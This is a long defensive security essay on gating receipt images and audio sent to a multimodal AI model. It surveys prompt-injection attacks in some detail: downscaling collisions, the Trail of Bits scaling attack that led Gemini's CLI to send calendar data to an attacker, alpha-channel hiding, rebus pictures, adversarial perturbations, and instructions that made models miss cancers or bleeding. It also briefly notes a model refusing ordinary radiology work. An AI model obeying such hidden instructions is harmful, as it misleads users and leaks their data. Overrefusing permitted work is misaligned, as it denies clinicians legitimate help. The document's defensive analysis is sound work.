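Re-encoding deals with complicated formats by replacing the sender's file. The gate decodes the picture and writes a new file from the pixels alone. If d(f) is the grid of pixels decoded from a file f, and e is the encoder, the new file is

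g = e(d(f))

The operator's own encoder builds the new file only from the old file's decoded pixels, so two files with the same pixels produce the same result. This removes anything that doesn't affect the pixels, including metadata, comments, thumbnails, data after the end marker and a second format mixed in with the first. The encoder also writes a conventional file, which the next decoder is less likely to misread.

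With a lossless encoder, d(g) = d(f), so every pixel stays the same. A JPEG encoder changes the pixels slightly, but the printed total must stay legible for the assistant to do its job, and an instruction printed below it will generally stay legible too. Re-encoding therefore removes data outside the pixels but largely preserves any message visible in them. Similarly, writing audio samples to a new file drops the tags and cover art but keeps every spoken word.

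OWASP's guide says that rewriting an image "destroys any kind of malicious content injected in an image". That is reasonable for a web server, where the concern is code hidden in the file, but false for a model that reads the picture, because printed instructions survive the rewrite. Stronger compression would not solve this, because it would also degrade legitimate text, such as the date and total on a receipt. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read.

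Removing metadata may affect the model less than expected. Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI says its models don't process an image's metadata or original file name. But other software in the system might copy a caption from the metadata into the request. Before discarding the metadata, the gate should use the colour profile to convert the colours, just as it applies the orientation.

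Re-encoding a file can't protect the decoder it relies on, because the decoder must read the original file first. Re-encoding should therefore run in a sandbox.

Content disarm and reconstruction applies the same approach to documents. The software takes a file apart, discards scripts and other active content, and builds a new file from what remains. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* presents this as a way to avoid depending on antivirus software, and Everfox recommends it instead of increasingly elaborate checkers. Both companies sell such products. Taking apart a complicated document also requires a complicated parser, which an attacker can target.

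The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a design that addresses this weakness, called *Pattern: Safely Importing Data*. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* summarises the design's philosophy as "transform and verify". In Glasswall's version, software converts a complex file into a simple type, then a separate device verifies the result using a chip with circuits configured for that task. Such systems often include a data diode, which allows data to flow in only one direction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists data diodes among the common components of links between networks with different levels of trust.

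Separating the converter from the verifier matters because the converter is the part a malicious file is most likely to compromise. The verifier accepts only a format simple enough to check completely, so an attacker who compromises the converter can still send a misleading picture through, but not a malformed one.

NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says this kind of technology has been used mainly in defence and intelligence. It recommends the approach to other organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from them. It assumes attackers can find unknown flaws and chain them together. A company processing receipts doesn't need special chips, but it can copy the arrangement cheaply. The sandboxed decoder acts as the converter, and a few lines of code outside the sandbox verify the dimensions and count the bytes.

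### The two versions of a PDF page

Suppose the operator wants the assistant to read PDF invoices instead of sending them to accounts. The extracted text can differ from what is visible on the rendered page, because text may be white on a white background, be hidden under a picture or use a font whose shapes don't match the stored characters.

Invisible text in a PDF can be harmless. Many scanners make PDFs searchable by placing an invisible layer of recognised text over the image of the page, so a gate that rejected every PDF with invisible text would reject these ordinary scans.

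The main providers give the model both a document's extracted text and images of its pages. OpenAI does this for models that can process images, and its detail setting affects only the images, so the model receives the text regardless. Anthropic sends an image of each page along with the extracted text, and Google does much the same for its Gemini 3 models. An employee who approves an invoice on screen may therefore see only part of what the model received.

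The result also depends on how the application calls the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Amazon's Converse interface uses only extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. OpenAI extracts the text of Word files but not their embedded pictures, so a receipt pasted in as a photograph would never reach the model, while hidden text in the same document could.

The operator's policy has to specify which version of a file the model gets, and the gate has to produce it. Extracted text preserves digits exactly, and a filter can search it. But a plain scan has no text to extract, and extraction passes hidden instructions to the model along with the visible words.

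Rendering the pages in the sandbox and sending only the images removes the scripts, attachments and text layer. The person reviewing a claim should see those same images, since two PDF programs may draw a page differently. The operator could also compare the total in the text layer with the total on the rendered page and send mismatches to accounts, though this would wrongly reject some files when the text reader misreads a digit.

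Images suit the receipt assistant best because the gate already has rules for them. An A4 page rendered at 200 dots per inch is about 1,650 by 2,340 pixels, well within the policy's limits. An invoice with several pages would still go to a person, since the policy permits only one image per claim.

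## When the model receives a different image from the one checked

Even if the gate rebuilds a receipt without changing a pixel, the model service usually resizes the image afterwards. If the gate runs its checks before the resize, it approves an image the model never receives. Shrinking the image may remove content the gate detected at full size and may also introduce content the gate couldn't detect.

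### Resizing as a linear map

Most resizing software computes each pixel of the small picture as a weighted sum of nearby pixels in the large one. The weights depend on the two sizes and the type of filter, but not on what the picture shows, so resizing is a linear map apart from rounding at the end. If the vector x holds the pixels of the large picture, the small picture is Kx, where K is a matrix with one row for each output pixel.

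Suppose a filter averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, so that a row of four brightness values, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white), becomes a row of two. The matrix K then has two rows, (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). An even grey row, x = (100, 100, 100, 100), becomes (100, 100). A striped row, y = (180, 20, 180, 20), also becomes (100, 100), because the average of 180 and 20 is 100.

The difference between the two rows is d = y − x = (80, −80, 80, −80), and K sends it to zero. Whenever Kd = 0,

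Ky = K(x + d) = Kx + Kd = Kx

The vectors that K sends to zero make up its null space. Adding one of them to a picture changes the large version but leaves the small version unchanged, as long as every pixel stays between 0 and 255.

Shrinking a picture always leaves a large null space. If K turns n pixels into m, the null space has at least n − m dimensions. For a 12-megapixel photograph reduced to 336 by 336 pixels, that is about 11.9 million dimensions in each colour channel. In an ordinary photograph the lost detail is mostly unimportant fine texture, but an attacker can choose what to put in the null space.

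Suppose the receipt gate runs a text reader on the full-size picture and admits it only if the word "total" appears. A sender could draw that word in a pattern that the resize removes. The gate would find the word, but the model would receive a picture without it. The model cannot recover the difference, because the picture has the same pixel values after the resize whether or not the word was there before.

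### Exact collisions in real preprocessing

Real filters are more complicated than a pairwise average, and pixel values have to be whole numbers. A null vector with fractional entries must be rounded before it is added to an image, and after rounding it no longer cancels exactly. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 rounded patterns. None produced an exact match, and about 1 per cent of the output values still differed.

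Cakiroglu and colleagues avoided this problem by working with the resizing software's own arithmetic. The software stores its weights as fixed-point numbers, which are effectively integers, so resizing is multiplication by an integer matrix K, apart from the final rounding. They proved that every fixed-point downscaler has integer null vectors. An image can contain one only if none of the vector's entries is larger than 255, the most by which two 8-bit pixels can differ. When a bicubic filter (a common type that combines 16 neighbouring pixels) halves a picture, there is a null vector whose largest entry is 3. When the same filter shrinks a picture by a factor of 1.5, every null vector away from the borders has an entry above five billion, so no image can contain it.

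They then examined 20 bicubic configurations taken from released models. They could construct a collision for 17 of them, all of which shrank the picture by a whole number (2, 3, 4 or 6). They couldn't for the other three, which used factors of 1.5 or 2.5. But that result covers only their method of construction. The final rounding can still make two particular pictures come out identical even if the difference between them isn't in the null space.

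In tests on three models, the two images in each of 45 test pairs reached the model as identical data. The same was true of all 24 pairs built for four other preprocessing pipelines. Thirty control attempts without downscaling produced no such pairs.

Cakiroglu and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model that checks reasoning about images can tell a failure of reasoning from a failure to receive the evidence. For cases where the answer was certain, they made pairs of different pictures that reached the model as the same array. In one such pair, for example, one picture contained two marks and the other three. Any model's accuracy on such a pair averages exactly one half, however long it reasons.

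Collisions of this kind are unlikely to happen by accident. None of the 200 benchmark images that Cakiroglu and colleagues tried had a native size that gave a whole-number factor. Even after they resized the images to suit the method, only 48 produced matching pairs at the contrast they used, and the marks were clearly legible in 8. But an attacker can choose a suitable size, and the receipt policy makes this easy by allowing anything from 600 to 6,000 pixels on each side.

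Changing the filter doesn't solve the problem, because Cakiroglu and colleagues found none that prevented their construction at every ratio. Lanczos, a filter that combines a wider neighbourhood of pixels, prevented it at factors of 2 and 3 but not at 6 or 8. At whole-number factors, area averaging is the same as the simple average in the example above, and it allowed exact collisions. Earlier researchers had reported that area averaging resists scaling attacks, but they were studying the opposite problem, in which a message appears only after the picture shrinks.

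### Messages that appear when the picture shrinks

Some filters give certain pixels much more weight than others. Nearest-neighbour resizing is the extreme case, as it keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. It turns the striped row (180, 20, 180, 20) into (180, 180) if it keeps the first pixel of each pair, or (20, 20) if it keeps the second. Averaging gives (100, 100). The same file can become a light, dark or medium picture depending on the software. An attacker who knows which pixels carry the most weight can use them to control the small picture, and use the remaining pixels to keep the large one looking ordinary.

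Detail too fine for the smaller grid can turn into a coarser pattern that wasn't visible before, which signal engineers call aliasing. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes high frequencies as folding into the range of low ones. The standard remedy is an anti-aliasing filter, which blurs away the finest detail before the software drops any pixels. Natural images contain little detail that fine, so the blurring does them little harm.

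In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that the weakness affected products in use. Its researchers made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed instructions to the model once the system had scaled them down. They demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

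In the command-line demonstration, the user uploaded an image and the hidden instructions led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The tool showed no preview, and the default configuration for the connected service, Zapier, automatically approved every action. Vertex AI Studio did display the image, but at its original resolution, so the user did not see the version the model received.

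Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and the attack takes some preparation. Image libraries implement filters of the same name differently, so the researchers first had to identify each product's implementation by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. This step makes the attack harder to apply widely, but it shows that keeping the preprocessing secret is poor protection.

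Trail of Bits advises against downscaling images at all and recommends limiting upload dimensions instead. It says a system that has to transform an image should show the user the version the model receives. The firm considers it unreliable to defend a system by looking for the least vulnerable downscaling filter. It regards restrictions on the model's actions as the strongest protection, and says text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it.

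Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report a much higher success rate than their evidence supports. Their program makes small changes to an image, sends it to the model, scores the reply and tries again. It succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, although the abstract gives 84.5 per cent. All the trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a set of 20 images.

The paper reports no control in which the model received the altered images without downscaling, so the changes alone may have misled the model. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The first method took an average of 23.4 rounds to succeed but only about 12.5 calls to the model per trial, even though each round is supposed to include a call. The experiment suggests that feedback can help an attacker, but the 87 to 91 per cent range isn't a reliable measure of how often scaling attacks work.

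### Comparing several sizes

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of image size more carefully. They generated 300 images of textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with instructions hidden in the texture. They counted an attack as successful only if a model failed to report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after they shrank the image.

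Across four commercial models, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 58.75 per cent at 64 by 64 pixels. It fell to 17.68 per cent at 128 pixels, 6.85 per cent at 224 and 5.60 per cent at 336. Few services would shrink a document to 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a stress test. The decline is good news for the receipt assistant, which needs a much larger picture to read small print.

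Models also reported hidden text far more often than they obeyed it. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages for two AI agents to browse, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67 per cent of runs, up from 37.33 per cent with images from a simpler generator. Harmful actions rose only from 2.33 to 4.00 per cent. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern.

A separate experiment on one open model tested five general-purpose treatments: area resampling, a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking. None helped, probably because the hidden letters are large shapes that the texture disguises at full size. Blurring removes fine detail, which would weaken a message that depends on aliasing, but here it removes the disguise and leaves the message.

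Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text in the 512-pixel image with the text in nine smaller versions, made with three filters at each of three sizes. It rejects the image if words absent from the large version appear consistently in the small ones. They also tested ScaleGuard against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Attack images | Success without it | Success with it | Attacks it rejected |
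|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general treatments | 100 | 68% | 67–69% | They don't reject images |
| ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ScaleGuard, adaptive attack | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% |

The adaptive attack was less successful overall, but ScaleGuard caught a smaller share of it. The attackers had only one round of training against the detector, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The results also depend on how strictly the researchers judged whether a model had recovered the text. With a stricter judge, the attack success rate in the first test was only 15.7 per cent without the defence, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7 per cent.

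ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, but that sample is too small to rule out a false rejection rate of about 4 per cent, which would mean some 200 refusals a month for a service handling 5,000 receipts. The detector also has to process ten views of every picture. This may be worthwhile for a service that must accept images of any size, but fixing the size is simpler for an operator who can do so.

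### Transparency

A picture can also change without any resizing. Many PNG files have a fourth channel besides red, green and blue, called the alpha channel, which records how opaque each pixel is. Software that displays the picture blends it with a background:

displayed value = a × stored value + (1 − a) × background value

Here a is the opacity, from 0 to 1. A pixel stored as black (0) with an opacity of 0.2 appears light grey (204) on a white background (255). If a program discards the alpha channel, the same pixel appears black.

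*AlphaDog*, a 2025 security conference paper by Xia and Chen, examined how 80 open-source image recognition models and 20 cloud services handle the alpha channel, which stores an image's transparency. Ninety-eight of the 100 discarded it, and the other two blended the picture with a white or black background. An attacker can therefore make a file in which a person sees one picture and the model receives another. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 miles per hour and ChatGPT reported 75.

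Xia and Chen generated 6,500 of these images and report a success rate of 100 per cent. The high rate makes sense because the model doesn't have to make a mistake. It receives a clear picture of whatever the attacker chose and describes it correctly. The attack's main restriction is that it works only in greyscale, since one opacity value affects all three colours equally. This does little to protect an expense system, because most receipts are black print on white paper.

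Web browsers usually display images on a white background, but some desktop image viewers use grey, which can reveal traces of the hidden picture unless the attacker keeps it very dark. In a small study, 20 participants recognised the harmless pictures without noticing anything wrong.

Xia and Chen propose a detector that blends each file with 256 shades of grey and compares the results with the picture that remains when the alpha channel is removed. If the two share almost no brightness levels, the detector flags the file. It correctly classified 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary ones, but only its inventors have tested it.

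The receipt policy doesn't need the detector because it permits only three colour channels. However, the app removes transparency from screenshots before sending them, and it shouldn't do this by dropping the alpha channel. That would complete the attack, because the resulting file would have three channels and pass the gate, but contain the picture that the employee never saw. The app should instead blend the screenshot with white and show the employee the result.

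PNG files can also store transparency in a separate chunk, which a gate may miss if it looks only at the declared colour type. The gate should refuse a file with such a chunk or blend the picture before any check, rather than silently delete the chunk, which would repeat the same mistake.

### The same problem in sound

Audio models have a close equivalent of this problem. Many convert recordings to 16,000 samples per second, a rate that can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. Polezhaev, Anjum and Gormish (2026), in *SpectralBridge*, point out that such a model receives identical input from two recordings that differ only above this limit.

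Polezhaev and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pairs of recordings that had the same content below 8,000 hertz and different sounds above it. An unmodified model, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the target sounds with 51.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they shifted the upper frequencies down into the range the model could process and supplied them as a second input, accuracy rose to 69.7 per cent.

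Resampling software normally filters out high frequencies first. Without that filter, they would fold into the lower range, so a tone at 10,000 hertz would appear at 6,000. A sound that most adults can barely hear could then reach the model as a clear one.

Attackers can also exploit the filter. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes adding high-pitched tones to a spoken command. A listener hears the tones, which can be painful, but the preprocessing filter removes them before the command reaches the speech recogniser.

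Converting stereo to mono creates another null space. If the software averages the left and right channels, a sound that is positive in one channel and equally negative in the other cancels out, just as 80 and −80 did in the striped row. A person wearing headphones would hear it, but the model would receive silence.

A gate for voice notes should therefore do the conversion itself, with a proper filter, and check the mono recording at the model's sample rate. Anyone reviewing the voice note should listen to that version too.

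### Fixing the size before the check

Let P stand for everything the model service does to a picture before the encoder receives it. A gate that checks the upload x has learned something about x, but the model receives P(x). The operator can close the gap by having the gate compute P(x) and check that. Alternatively, the gate can produce a picture y that the service will leave alone, so that

P(y) = y

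and then check y.

Copying P is fragile because the gate would need the same library, version and settings as the service, and the provider could change any of them. Even with access to the code, Cakiroglu and colleagues reproduced the resize exactly for only 27 of 28 combinations of filter and ratio.

Making P do nothing is more dependable. If the picture already has the model's input size and three 8-bit colour channels, P has nothing to resize or discard. The service will still rescale the pixel values to the encoder's input range, but it rescales each value separately and keeps different values different. Cakiroglu and colleagues explain that their construction can't work unless the resize shrinks the picture.

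The receipt policy can keep its generous limits for uploads, since accepting only one exact size would exclude nearly every phone photograph. The fixed size applies to the gate's output. After decoding the upload, the gate blends or refuses transparency and shrinks the picture to fit a frame of, say, 1,176 by 1,568 pixels, filling any empty space with white instead of stretching the picture. All the content checks run on this final image, and the gate sends exactly that image to the model.

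An attacker can still hide a message that appears when the gate shrinks the picture, but it now appears before the checks instead of after them, so a text reader has a chance to find it. The gate should save the picture as a PNG, because JPEG compression would alter the pixels again after the check.

The checking software can reintroduce the problem if it resizes the picture. A text reader that reduces every image to 800 pixels across checks a different image from the one the model will receive. The operator should choose a text reader that works at the fixed size, or configure it to do so.

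A preview has the same weakness. If the app shows the employee the processed picture, as Trail of Bits recommends, the phone will probably shrink it again to fit the screen. The employee should be able to zoom in until each pixel of the picture fills at least one pixel of the display. Accounts staff should review the processed picture too, and the company should store it with the claim, because an auditor who opened only the original upload could see a different receipt from the one the assistant read.

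Some models receive more than one version of a picture. VisualPRM-8B, one of the models that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, received nine tiles at half the original scale and a thumbnail at a sixth of it. With a model like this, no single picture size avoids all resizing. The gate has to create and check the thumbnail as well, or the operator has to turn off the thumbnail or choose another model.

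How well the operator can verify this depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts an open model can inspect the array directly. Cakiroglu and colleagues computed a cryptographic hash of the image processor's entire output, so changing a single value would change the hash. The operator could compute the same kind of hash when the gate approves the picture and again where the data enters the model, and stop the claim if the two differ.

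With a commercial service, the operator can't see the array, so the best available evidence is the provider's documentation and test pictures like those Trail of Bits used. If the model correctly describes a picture of fine stripes at the fixed size, that suggests the service hasn't shrunk it much, but doesn't prove that every pixel is intact. The operator should repeat the test regularly, because some services resize only pictures above a certain number of pixels. If the provider lowers that limit, the service will start to shrink some pictures it used to leave unchanged.

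### The cost in resolution

Resizing images to a fixed size discards detail from every larger photograph. If a receipt is photographed at 3,000 by 4,000 pixels with digits 40 pixels tall, resizing it to 336 by 336 pixels leaves the digits about 3 pixels tall, too small to tell a 3 from an 8. At 1,176 by 1,568 pixels, the digits would be almost 16 pixels tall and normally legible.

The larger size takes more computation to process. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, it produces 84 columns and 112 rows, or 9,408 patches, compared with 576 for the small square. Some models merge neighbouring patches to reduce the number of vectors, but the increase is still substantial. Many models can't accept such a picture without resizing it. The 20 configurations that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined all produced pictures of 576 pixels or less on a side, so the need for a fixed size may determine which model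 the operator can use.

The operator can recover some of the lost detail by improving the photograph. If the app shows a frame for the employee to fill with the bill, fewer pixels go to the table underneath. Cropping helps for the same reason, provided it happens before the checks. A very long supermarket bill may still be illegible and have to go to someone in accounts.

None of these studies measured how often a model misreads amounts at each size. The operator can measure this by running a few hundred receipts with known totals through the gate at several sizes and counting the errors. The smallest size with an acceptable error rate is the cheapest, but it may not be the best choice if the service also makes a thumbnail. A smaller picture produces a smaller thumbnail, and the hidden text in Zhao and colleagues' images became far easier for models to read below 224 pixels.

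## Permitted files that carry hostile content

Fixing the picture's size ensures that the gate checks the same pixels the model receives, but the gate still has to check whether those pixels are safe. The receipt policy's file rules cover format, dimensions, colour channels, frames and metadata, and an attacker's image can meet all of them.

### Why format rules can't tell the files apart

Let φ(x) be the list of format features that the gate measures for an input x, such as the file type, width, height and number of frames. If the policy looks only at these features, its decision is

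g(x) = h(φ(x))

where h is any rule that turns the features into "admit" or "refuse". Now take a legitimate file b and a malicious file m with the same features, so that φ(m) = φ(b). Then

g(m) = h(φ(m)) = h(φ(b)) = g(b)

The gate either admits both files, which lets the attack through, or refuses both, which falsely rejects b. No choice of h avoids this, however complicated. Randomising the decision doesn't help either, because both files would have the same chance of admission.

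The proof depends on the attacker being able to match the features, which is easy for a printed instruction. If two employees photograph receipts with the same phone and app, and one receipt has an instruction printed below the total, the photographs still have the same format, dimensions and colour channels. The compressed files may differ slightly in size, but long and short receipts differ by much more, so a size limit that admits ordinary receipts would also admit the one with the instruction.

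An attack that relies on a malformed file or on data after the end marker is harder to fit to the allowlist, because it changes a feature that the gate can measure.

### How much a valid picture can hold

A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three channels, holds

336 × 336 × 3 × 8 = 2,709,504 bits

A rule that fixes an image's size and colour mode still permits every combination of pixel values, because each combination is a valid image. The image can therefore carry much more information than a choice among 250 country codes, which holds just under 8 bits.

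Most of the combinations look like noise, and legible text needs far more space than the number of combinations suggests. At 8 by 12 pixels per letter, the small picture has room for 1,176 characters, or about 200 words. The larger frame of 1,176 by 1,568 pixels, which the receipt assistant needs for small print, has room for about 19,000. An instruction to approve a claim fits on a single line in either image.

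Requiring the picture to look like a particular receipt would still leave plenty of room. Suppose an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to notice. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, or about 4.1 bits, and the small picture has about 1.4 million bits in total. (The figure is lower for pure white paper, because a value of 255 can only go down.)

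Audio files have similar room for hostile content. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample holds 2.56 million bits, and any sequence of samples is a valid recording.

### Written and spoken instructions

The simplest way to put hostile content in a permitted file is to use ordinary writing. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) tested whether an instruction could make a model overlook a visible cancer. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. The models had to describe each image and fill in a template on abnormalities.

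Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 attacks between June and September 2024, in which they told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. They typed this instruction beside the image, wrote it in the image or wrote it in a separate image sent beforehand. In some images the writing was very small or almost the same colour as the background. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

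| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The last column combines all three ways of delivering the instruction, so it doesn't show the effect of attacks through images alone. Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate unusually, as the increase in missed lesions. By that measure, rates ranged from 33 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 67 per cent for GPT-4o.

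The experiment illustrates the proof about format in practice. The images that combined a scan with injected text and those that combined a scan with blank space were all 4,457 by 2,846 pixels, so a rule about dimensions would have treated them alike.

Hiding the writing made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14 per cent of lesions when the writing was faint, compared with 69 per cent when it was easy to see.

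Clusmann and colleagues also gave the same hostile image to a second copy of each model, which checked it for malicious content and reviewed the first copy's answer. This failed to protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

The study excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards prevented it from handling radiology images. Those safeguards amount to an effective content rule, since the model can't misread scans it refuses to process, but they also make it useless to a radiologist.

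A later study with some of the same researchers found similar weaknesses in newer models. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks that included detecting bleeding and finding objects left in the patient. When misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent and o4-mini-high's from 65 to 24 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL did worse, at 22 and 16 per cent. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

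In the bleeding test, the added text falsely stated that there was no bleeding. Because this was a finding rather than a command, a filter looking for orders addressed to an AI system might have missed it. A false statement that there was bleeding also worked, reducing Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70 to 3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as information from the surgical equipment. With this disguise, o4-mini-high was correct on half of the bleeding clips, the same as with a conspicuous overlay, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 93 per cent. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten such clips. An allowlist gate can't solve the problem by rejecting all text, because real equipment displays text over the video and genuine recordings would be rejected too. A receipt gate has the same problem, since receipts are mostly text.

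Both studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't show how often current models would fail.

Speech can carry the same messages as writing. A ten-second voice note holds about 25 words at an ordinary speaking rate, and its length, sample rate and format don't depend on which words are spoken. A gate could transcribe the recording and check the transcript, but a model that processes the audio directly may respond to something the transcription software missed.

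### Symbols without words

A picture can convey an instruction without containing text. NVIDIA's July 2025 post *Securing Agentic AI* describes sequences of pictures that work like a rebus, a puzzle in which images stand for words. A model shown a printer, a person waving and a globe wrote a program to print "Hello, world". Other sequences led models to produce commands that read or deleted a file.

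NVIDIA attributes this to the training of models such as Meta's Llama 4, which gives related words and pictures similar vectors. For example, the vector for an image patch showing the word "STOP" on a sign is close to the vector for the typed word. The models have also learned to solve visual puzzles, and in one demonstration the displayed reasoning described the task as deciphering a visual puzzle.

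A text reader that screens inputs would extract no words from a picture containing only symbols, so it would have nothing to compare with a list of permitted or forbidden phrases. Refusing every picture with symbols would block many receipts, which often show card logos, a shop's emblem or a recycling mark.

NVIDIA reports demonstrations without success rates, so its post shows that these attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. A long or precise instruction is probably harder to draw than to write. Like Trail of Bits, NVIDIA recommends confirmation before sensitive actions. It also urges developers to put more effort into checking a model's output.

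### Adversarial perturbations

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated an adversarial perturbation on PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. The model received a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?" It answered "stop" for the original photograph and "go" for the altered one.

The demonstration also shows that such an attack can succeed within 20 rounds of adjustment. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token it could produce next. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e raised to the difference between their logits. After four rounds, "stop" had a logit of 13.1 and "go" had 11.8, so "stop" was still nearly four times as likely. After 20 rounds, "stop" had fallen to 5.6 and "go" had risen to 13.7, so "go" was about 3,400 times as likely.

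A traditional image classifier can only choose between fixed classes, but PaliGemma 2 can produce any token in its vocabulary. NVIDIA used the same method to make it answer "eject", which a developer expecting "stop" or "go" might not have planned for. Perturbations can also affect a model's refusals. *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers bypassed safety mechanisms with nearly invisible changes to images.

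NVIDIA's attacker had complete access to the model, knew the exact question and altered pixels across the whole photograph. When NVIDIA confined the changes to a patch, like a sticker on the traffic light, the result depended heavily on placement, lighting and camera noise, and NVIDIA considered the patch unlikely to work as a physical sticker. An attacker can make a patch more robust by allowing for random movement and changes in brightness while computing it.

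A restaurant that prints a hostile pattern on a bill to attack the receipt assistant faces all these difficulties. A dishonest employee who can alter the file before uploading it has an easier task. The gate's resizing may spoil a perturbation computed for the original picture, but someone who knows the gate's settings can account for the resizing when computing it.

### Why a parameterised query has no equivalent

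Web developers have faced a similar problem for decades in an attack called SQL injection. A site might look up customers by surname and build each database query by pasting the visitor's entry between quotation marks. In SQL, the language most such databases use, a quotation mark inside the entry can end the surname early, and the database then reads the rest of the entry as part of the command.

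An allowlist of characters is only a partial remedy for SQL injection, because it has to permit the apostrophe in legitimate surnames such as O'Brien, and SQL uses the same character to mark the end of a piece of text. A parameterised query solves the problem properly by keeping the surname separate from the command. The database works out the command's structure with a placeholder for the surname, then fills in the surname as a value, so its characters can't change what the command does.

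A language model has no comparable step. It computes the probability of the next token from everything in its input:

p(next token | instructions, question, v₁, v₂, …, v₅₇₆)

Here the v's are the vectors from the small picture. Any vector can affect how the model continues. The model doesn't first fix the meaning of the operator's instructions and then insert the picture as a value.

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because a model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but he sees both methods as attempts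 to impose that distinction on the model. He thinks it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

This judgement applies to current models and doesn't rule out a future design that could enforce such a boundary. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged person can trick into using its privileges.

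Like OWASP, he recommends limits on what the system may do, and he cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A restaurant may state the price of a meal, but it has no authority to approve an expense claim, so a model that has just read the restaurant's bill shouldn't have that authority either.

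### Permitting only pictures of receipts

One natural response to the proof about format is to allowlist content instead, for example by admitting only pictures of receipts. Because no exact rule defines a receipt in terms of pixel values, the gate would need a model trained on examples to distinguish a receipt from a photograph of a cat.

One option is a classifier that compares the picture with written descriptions. CLIP, a vision-language model whose two encoders learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, works this way. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector f, and the text encoder turns each description into a vector tᵢ. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, and the probability of description i is

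pᵢ = exp(cos(f, tᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, tⱼ)/T)

where T is a small constant. Suppose T is 0.01, and the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "a receipt" and 0.22 to "something else". The probability of a receipt is then 99.97 per cent. If the first similarity falls to 0.20, the probability falls to 12 per cent. Such a small change in angle can reverse the decision, and *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, describes the model as highly vulnerable to perturbations.

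CLIP's probabilities also depend on the descriptions on offer, and "something else" covers an enormous range of pictures. An out-of-distribution detector avoids having to describe everything outside the permitted class. It estimates whether an input resembles a set of normal examples. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, define it by a score S(x) and a threshold τ. The detector accepts x as familiar if

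S(x) ≥ τ

and otherwise treats it as foreign. This is an allowlist in which the list consists of every picture with a high enough score. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, review several ways to compute the score from an existing classifier.

| Score | What the detector computes | Sign of a foreign picture |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest probability the classifier gives to any class | No class is clearly the most likely |
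| Energy | One number that combines the logits for all classes | The logits are low overall |
| Distance | How far the picture's vector lies from those of known examples | The nearest known examples are far away |
| Consistency | How much the prediction changes when software flips or crops the picture | The prediction changes a lot |

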